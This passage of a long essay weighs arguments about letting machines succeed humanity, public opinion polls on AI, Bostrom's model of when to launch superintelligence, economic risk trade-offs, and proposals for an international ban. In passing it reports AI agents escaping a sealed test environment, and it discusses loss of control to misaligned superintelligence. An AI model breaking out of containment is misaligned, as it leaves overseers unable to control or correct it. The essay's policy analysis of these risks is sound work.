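3. We should want the future to contain as much value as possible, whoever has it.
4. So it could be good for machines to replace us.

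The first premise is appealing. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asks why somebody who would care about an adopted child shouldn't care about one built from electronic parts. If the built child could suffer, its lack of human DNA would be a poor reason to ignore it.

But the premises mostly support adding machine minds, not removing human ones. Suppose human lives contain 100 units of value and machine lives would contain 1,000. A universe with both would contain 1,100. Replacing people would increase the total only if machines could produce more than 100 extra units with the resources people need. That might be true on a crowded Earth, but the rest of the universe has a great deal of room, and successionists generally expect machines to go there.

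#### Would anyone be there?

The second premise requires machines that are conscious, meaning that they have experiences. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander worries that consciousness might occur in only a few kinds of information processing. Machines could then outcompete people while feeling nothing, and a universe full of such machines might contain no value. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with the leading scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one.

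Faggella could accept all this, because he thinks consciousness is what people should be trying to pass on. He compares it to a flame and humanity to a torch that may not be its best carrier. Moravec expected machine awareness to develop into something comparable with ours. Neither man explains how we could tell whether a machine is conscious. A system that has learned from human writing can describe grief convincingly whether or not it feels any. If people handed over the world because they believed such descriptions, and they were wrong, nobody would be left to discover the mistake.

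Alexander would also want the successors to be distinct individuals and to care about art and philosophy. Some of his readers object that joy is just as good if it comes from something we wouldn't recognize as art. Alexander doubts that merging with machines would let people avoid the choice. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine alone, but now the human adds nothing.

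#### Williams and the human prejudice

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for our own species in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published after his death in 2003. As *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains, he was answering critics who say that being human is a bare biological fact, like skin colour, and that we should care about qualities such as rationality or the ability to suffer. Williams asked why those qualities matter. If they matter because we care about them, then being human can matter for the same reason. Anyone who thinks they matter regardless of what anyone cares about has to explain what that could mean, since Williams saw no sign that our best qualities were "being cheered on by the universe".

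Williams's view directly challenges Sutton's, since it holds that the universe has no point of view to take. Williams imagined aliens who are wiser and better than us and who conclude that removing us would improve the universe. He thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could say the same about race. Williams knew that people have used group loyalty to excuse terrible things, and he didn't think loyalty to humanity justified cruelty to animals. But he gave no rule for telling good loyalties from bad ones. He also charged that his opponents need a cosmic viewpoint, but the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that somebody can believe from an entirely human point of view that humans are no more important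 than other creatures.

Grau accepts that Williams has no real argument against a person who values sentience and simply doesn't value humanity as such. So Williams shows that siding with humanity needn't be a mistake, but he can't show that successionists are mistaken. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession*, a critique of successionism, identifies the difficulty in making a stronger argument: once we say what makes people valuable, something else may turn out to have more of it.

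#### Replacement without permission

Alexander relies on rights instead. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and have hopes and dreams. He thinks even Page would want humanity to fight back, and that calling this speciesist would be as strange as calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He would be most willing to accept AI as a successor if it didn't take over by force.

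One reader replies that people approve of resistance largely because it deters future attacks, whereas superintelligence would arrive only once. But people who resist a murderer aren't usually thinking about deterrence, and most of us would think a victim had the right to resist even if no other attack could happen.

Alexander's argument has little bearing on a peaceful succession. *Why I am not a successionist* describes a hypothetical one in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. That differs from chimpanzees evolving into something better, because the llamas aren't their descendants. A successionist could reply that adoptive parents love children who aren't their descendants, but those parents choose to adopt, and the chimpanzees never chose to be sterilized.

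Pope Leo XIV gives a religious answer in his first encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026. Vox quotes him on the "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Catholics believe that God made every person in his own image, so a person's dignity doesn't depend on ability, and a cleverer machine can't outrank a person. On this view, people have the cosmic importance that Williams thought nobody had. This argument has less to offer people who don't share the faith, though many of them agree that a newborn's worth doesn't depend on its intelligence.

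Vox objects that the pope's kind of humanism treats human nature as fixed, even though farming has already reshaped our jaws and we will presumably keep changing. That is a fair criticism of any humanism that forbids all enhancement, but people can change a great deal without agreeing that something else should replace them.

Sutton comes close to his critics on this point. He told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". If he means it, succession would be acceptable only if people wanted it.

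### What people tell pollsters

Hardly any polls cover succession. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to other minds, came closest with three surveys in 2021 and 2023, which covered 3,500 Americans in total. In 2023, 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI and 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Yet 71 per cent agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect. Many people apparently oppose creating sentient AI but think it should be treated well if it exists.

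In an April 2025 report, the Pew Research Center compared the public's views on AI with those of experts. It surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 American experts, found through AI conferences, between August and October. Among other things, it asked whether AI would affect the United States positively or negatively over the next 20 years, and whether more AI in daily life made people feel more excited or more concerned.

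| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be positive | 17% | 56% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Government won't go far enough in regulating AI | 58% | 56% |

The experts know more about AI but also have careers in it, which may explain part of the gap on personal benefit. The two groups' agreement about regulation is more telling.

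The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Given several policies to choose from, 64 per cent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development with little regulation.

The institute released the poll in the same month as its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Only supporters sign a petition, so the signatures can't measure public opinion. The poll is better evidence, but "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with, and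 respondents who chose it didn't have to consider how many patients might die waiting for better medicine. The 64 per cent also combines those who would accept superintelligence one day with those who never would.

American opinion of AI doesn't seem to have improved since. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March 2026, 57 per cent said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34 per cent said the opposite.

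#### Outside the United States

Public opinion of AI varies widely between countries. In the first half of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries, including about 28,000 adults outside the United States, whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned, 16 per cent were more excited, and 42 per cent felt both equally. Half of Americans and Italians were more concerned, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were.

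The polling company Ipsos found an even larger gap in 2024, when it asked nearly 24,000 adults in 32 countries whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. In China, 83 per cent agreed, as did 80 per cent in Indonesia, compared with 39 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in the Netherlands. Ipsos polls online, and its samples in countries such as China and Indonesia are richer, more urban and better educated than the population, so some of the enthusiasm may come from the people most likely to gain from AI. People may also be more hopeful where incomes have recently risen rapidly alongside new technology.

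Neither survey asked about superintelligence. A person in Jakarta who likes a translation app has given no opinion on machines that surpass humanity.

#### What AI researchers expect

In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent or more.

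The researchers also gave a probability for AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Randomly chosen groups saw different versions of the question.

| What the question asked about | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing this at any time | 5% | 16% |
| AI advances causing this within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Humans' inability to control AI causing this | 10% | 19% |

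Losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the third answer shouldn't be higher than the first. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the danger easier to imagine. If the wording can double the median answer among specialists, nobody should rely heavily on any single figure. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted replied, and they did so before AI began proving famous theorems and breaking out of test environments. Still, the survey shows that concern about extinction was common among researchers, not just a few campaigners.

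### Do the polls or the users tell us more?

Most people know little about the AI questions they are asked to judge. In the median country Pew surveyed, only about a third of people had heard or read a lot about AI. Few people have thought about superintelligence, and someone who first meets the idea in a questionnaire may answer differently a week later.

More than a billion people now use AI. An enthusiast could say that this use is a better guide than polls to what people want, because people can tell a pollster they are worried without giving anything up. The argument has some merit, since many people who say they value their privacy give it away for a small discount. What people use AI for does show that they want help with letters, homework and computer code.

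But people can use today's AI without agreeing to what companies build next. A student may use a chatbot because everyone else in the class does, and would perhaps prefer that nobody did. She can't prevent superintelligence by closing her account. The polls therefore don't contradict people's use of AI, because people can like the tools they have and still not want machines that surpass humans.

Some people oppose AI because they see it as another way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense. Jasmine Sun, who writes about the AI industry, discussed these "AI populists" in an interview with Qureshi (2026). In the United States they have mostly protested and voted against data centres, though one attacker threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Sun expects the anger to continue until people feel they will share in AI's gains. A share in the gains might persuade these opponents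 to accept superintelligence, but people who think it could kill them would still object.

### Does such a change need public consent?

A surgeon needs a patient's permission even for an operation that will probably help. The argument for consent is that a company likewise needs people's agreement before it pursues a project that could kill them or take away their control over their future, even if its intentions are good. How large a risk is worth taking is a separate question, since a patient may refuse even a sensible operation.

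Eight billion people will never all agree, and requiring unanimity would let one person block a cure for everyone else. So consent would have to mean something weaker, such as a decision by elected governments after a serious public debate. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "strong public buy-in" but doesn't specify how to measure it or whether it requires a majority in each country.

The usual reply, that earlier technologies never had public consent, describes past practice and doesn't show what should happen. Nobody voted on the printing press or the internet, and the weavers who objected to power looms had no vote at all. Sutton makes a similar point when he says most people have no influence over who controls atomic bombs. But few people would recommend Britain's treatment of the weavers as a model.

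The reply is also partly false, because voters and governments can refuse a technology, even one that has already cost a fortune. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to start its first nuclear power station, which was already complete. Just over 50 per cent voted no, and the plant never opened. Many countries have banned human cloning, although nobody had yet cloned a person.

A country that refused superintelligence could still be harmed if another country built it. Austrian voters rejected nuclear power in 1978, but fallout from Chernobyl reached Austria eight years later, and a superintelligence that escaped human control would be much harder to contain within one country than fallout. American voters would also be deciding for people in Manila and Jakarta, many of whom seem more hopeful about AI than Americans are. If consent is necessary, it has to be international, and no institution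 yet exists that could ask for it.

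## Is the risk worth taking, and how soon?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out what people alive today stand to gain and lose from superintelligence. He adopts a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by what it does to people who exist or will exist anyway. An impersonal view, which also counts the good of possible people whose existence depends on the choice, leads to a very different answer.

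Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Other writers have compared it to Russian roulette, but a person can stay safe by refusing to play Russian roulette, while about 170,000 people already die every day even without superintelligence.

### When would the gamble lengthen lives?

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x must be below about 97 per cent.

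The general condition is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. Life expectancy is 1 divided by the death rate, so the two rates are 1/40 and 1/1,400 in the example. The terms q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk if life is as good as now | Highest risk if life is twice as good |
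|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

If life expectancy were all that mattered, even 20 extra years would make up for a one-in-three chance of killing everybody. Bostrom has told critics that the 97 per cent figure only shows when life expectancy goes up, and that he isn't calling such a risk acceptable.

### How long is it worth waiting?

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is now 20 per cent. In Bostrom's model, 2.5 per cent of people die during a year's delay. If the launch had gone ahead without the delay, they would have had an 80 per cent chance of surviving it and living for centuries. Since 80 per cent of 2.5 is 2, the delay lengthens the average life only if it cuts the risk by more than about 2 percentage points.

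Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the waiting time is negative, launching at once is best. The formula amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The table applies it to several cases.

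| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Launching early is better if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. The longest waits are justified when progress is between these extremes. A risk of 10 per cent, which is at the upper end of the median answers AI researchers have given in surveys, would justify a delay only if safety work removed about a fifth of it each year.

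### Impatience, long lives and the worst off

These results assume that a year of life in the year 3000 is worth as much as next year. Bostrom also tries discounting, which means counting later years for less. At his middle rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never then drops from 97 to 44 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on people valuing their lives centuries from now as much as the next few decades.

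Discounting the future also makes the best wait longer. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, discounting lengthens the best wait from eight months to more than two and a half years. But if life after the launch would be twice as good as now, people who discount the future have a reason to want it sooner, and with the same risk it becomes best not to wait at all.

Extra years may also matter less to someone who already has many. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. He adjusts for this using a figure from health economics, and longer waits become worthwhile as a result. But the adjustment is mild. Without discounting, it makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. Someone with these preferences would still accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death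 for a 60 per cent chance of doubling their remaining life. I doubt many people would, and anyone more cautious should want to wait longer.

The best date also differs from person to person. At a 20 per cent risk, someone with five years left to live should accept another year's delay only if it cuts the risk by about 16 percentage points. For a young person with 60 years left, a cut of just over 1 point is enough. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since many of them are old, sick or poor.

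Bostrom considers the opposite view, that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and further years add little. This view would give priority to the young and favour a longer delay. He rejects it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which he assumes superintelligence would cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, in which over two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

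### Going fast and then stopping

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then pause before deploying it widely. During the pause, safety researchers could test the system itself, rather than only its weaker predecessors, and use it to help with their research. He expects safety research to progress very rapidly for some weeks or months, fairly rapidly for about another year, and much more slowly after that. In many of the cases he models, the best pause therefore lasts between a few months and a few years.

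In one version of the model, the length of the pause depends on repeated tests of the system. Researchers launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. This works better than choosing a date in advance, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

The advice relies on the assumption that there will be an early burst of safety progress. It also requires the finished system to stay contained while its developers study it. OpenAI's agents got out of a sealed test environment in July 2026, and they were much less capable than the system Bostrom has in mind. If containment fails, developers may lose the chance to pause when he thinks a pause would do the most good.

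Bostrom favours a leading company using its lead to work on safety, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he acknowledges that any lead is now only a few months. His calculations are also for someone who can choose when the whole world gets superintelligence, and nobody can. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the developers who most fear a catastrophe, and who least trust their rivals' precautions, have the strongest incentive to go fast. Developing AI quickly with a plan to pause later could strengthen that incentive and leave less time for the pause.

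### If future people count

More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom (2003) had worked through the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, could support at least 10 trillion more human lives for every second sooner that people settled it. This is a reason to hurry, but avoiding extinction matters more. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny part of the possible future that extinction would lose entirely. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1 per cent of the future if it lasts a billion years.

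On the person-affecting view, a year's delay is justified only if it cuts a 20 per cent risk by at least about 2 percentage points. On the impersonal view, a cut of one ten-millionth of a percentage point is enough. These thresholds differ by a factor of about 20 million, so disagreement about ethics can matter far more here than any disagreement about the speed of safety research.

The 2003 paper already contained the main idea of the new one. Bostrom wrote then that someone with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, because people alive today could benefit from the new technology only if it came in time. So he may not have changed his mind about the arguments, though he now works out different ones in detail. He planned a companion analysis from the impersonal view but says he may never write it.

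People can care about future people and still reject the impersonal conclusion. It treats preventing a happy person from existing as a loss comparable to ending a life, but many people think nobody is harmed if a possible person never exists. The conclusion also doesn't support giving up superintelligence forever, because Bostrom counts a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe too.

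### How much is extra wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs higher living standards against the risk of extinction. He supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000, or about six times average consumption, so a 1 per cent risk is equivalent to losing about 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the gain. If the risk were 2 per cent, the equivalent loss would be 12 per cent, and society should stop using the AI immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

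As people get richer, they should become less willing to risk their lives for more money. How quickly their willingness falls depends on a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk has reached 4 per cent.

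Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk worth taking for several kinds of success. In the last column, AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

When γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because consumption can improve a person's life only so much. Longer lives justify much more risk, because people would then be risking years of life to gain more of them.

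The surveys of life satisfaction fit a γ of about 1 at today's incomes, but that pattern can't continue indefinitely as incomes rise, so γ is probably higher for very rich people. If so, the case for taking a large risk depends mainly on longer lives, except for people who are still poor. Jones notes that poor people have more reason to gamble for higher living standards.

Jones also finds that giving more weight to the future doesn't always favour caution. It lowers the acceptable risk if AI makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives. If AI halves the death rate, however, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because Jones's society has to accept the risk now or never use the AI. He acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower, and the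 impersonal view favours so much patience because it allows for that option.

### Would people take this bet?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, and the new paper shocked him. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom considers almost nothing except how long and how well people now alive would live. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. His guess is easy to believe, because people want their children to grow up and many want humanity to survive them.

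Bostrom thinks the effects of people's concern for one another roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may want to delay the launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want to hurry it for hers. Häggström replies that this leaves out people who aren't born yet, whom he also cares about. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but people can care much less about the future than about themselves and still care whether humanity goes extinct.

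Even modest concern for future generations would change the result a great deal. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its remaining level each year, the best launch for people who care only about themselves comes after about nine years, at a risk of 32 per cent. Giving up a tenth of their life expectancy, a fairly small sacrifice, would let them wait nearly 22 years and halve the risk to about 16 per cent.

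Another critic pointed out that the model treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone the same as the certainty of killing 97 per cent of people. Killing nearly everybody so that the rest could live for centuries would be monstrous. Yet anyone who cares about humanity's survival should think Bostrom's gamble is worse, because it would usually leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. Both points are reasonable, but neither justifies ignoring whether a disaster leaves survivors.

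#### Who is the patient?

Unlike surgery, which risks only the patient's life, building superintelligence would risk everyone's. Häggström thinks it should require the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom has said that the process that decides the outcome probably won't be the most legitimate one, so it is useful to ask which way people should try to push it. That forecast may well be right, but it doesn't entitle a company to make the decision, especially when a cautious 20-year-old and a dying 85-year-old would reasonably choose different dates for building superintelligence.

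One commenter in the online discussion expected people to quote the surgery comparison and ignore the qualifications, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Häggström complains that the qualifications let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as results of a calculation, and thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chooses to publish first. Bostrom defends his analysis as one part of a larger moral picture and says it doesn't support any policy by itself. This is a normal way for philosophers to work, but a reader who remembers only the advice about harbours would not realise how much the paper leaves out.

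#### What if the long lives never come?

Nobody knows whether superintelligence could give people 1,400 years of life, and even Amodei's optimistic medical forecast reaches only 150. Bostrom's simple case can favour launching at a substantial risk even if 1,400 years is unlikely. If a successful launch had a 1-in-10 chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise left people with 40, it would bring an average of 176 years. Launching would then raise life expectancy at any risk below 77 per cent. If the chance were 1 in 100, the limit would be about 25 per cent.

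That calculation assumes that everyone would receive the treatment and that death is the worst possible outcome. Some critics fear that whoever controls the machines might keep other people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying. Bostrom's simple formula leaves out this possibility. He notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would improve the gamble's effect on life expectancy, but surviving under its control might not be much of a benefit.

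#### Other ways to save the dying

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reject the idea that the sick must choose between superintelligence now and death. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they recommend ordinary medical research, narrow AI and brain preservation instead. They also point out that nobody seems to have asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for the chance of a cure.

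Bostrom's later models already let people launch at any date, not just now or never. He also agrees that better medicine would justify waiting longer. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them could expect to live to see it. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is without AGI, which is a serious gap because the whole case for hurrying depends on people dying while they wait.

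Brain preservation would store the brains of people who die now, in the hope that later medicine could revive them. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years*, an August 2026 essay that takes its title from a remark by Amodei, reports two surveys. The median neuroscientist gave a 40 per cent chance that a well-preserved brain keeps its long-term memories, and doctors typically gave a 25 per cent chance that a patient preserved this way could ever be revived.

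Those odds would help somewhat. If everyone who died had a one-in-four chance of revival after a successful launch, the loss from dying during the wait would be three-quarters as large. To be worthwhile at a 20 per cent risk, a year's delay would then have to cut the risk by about 1.5 percentage points instead of 2. Hardly anyone signs up for preservation today, and Bostrom thinks the social obstacles are formidable. The essay is more convincing when it says that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing shouldn't be so sure that it couldn't revive a well-preserved brain.

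### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025), an interview with Soares, gives two of their main reasons. Developers grow modern AI through training rather than designing each part, so they can't reliably predict or control what it will do. A mistake with a superintelligence would also leave nobody able to try again.

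*Why would making humans smarter help?* says that people are nowhere near solving alignment and can't yet tell a real solution from one that merely looks right. It doesn't treat the problem as impossible, and it expresses hope that more intelligent humans could do better. It also says it would be a great tragedy if nobody ever built minds smarter than ours.

Yudkowsky and Soares's estimates of the danger would justify a long delay even on Bostrom's person-affecting view. If the risk were 99 per cent and fell by 5 per cent of its remaining level each year, his formula would give a wait of about 22 years. Much of their disagreement with him is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is. But people following the formula would then launch at a risk of 32 per cent, which Yudkowsky and Soares would surely refuse to do.

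The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades, and suggests that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should concern governments. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), countries that sign would monitor any training run that uses more than 10²² arithmetic operations and ban any that uses more than 10²⁴. They would also ban further training of an existing model if that training uses more than 10²³ operations. Inspectors can measure computing, but better methods could produce a more dangerous system with the same amount of it.

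Bostrom lists many ways a ban could go wrong. Countries might cheat in secret or exempt their armed forces. Chips and methods could keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when it ended. An authority strong enough to enforce the ban everywhere could become tyrannical, and a temporary ban might never end. These are plausible dangers, but he doesn't estimate their likelihood, so he can't show that together they outweigh the danger of continuing. Several of them also apply much less to a short pause by a few companies than to a worldwide ban.

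Governments might also agree to a pause out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states and finds that pausing becomes a state's best choice once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. That threshold depends on the gap in capability between the rivals. The model uses a risk estimate of 15 per cent, but a government that thought the risk much lower could use the same model to justify racing.
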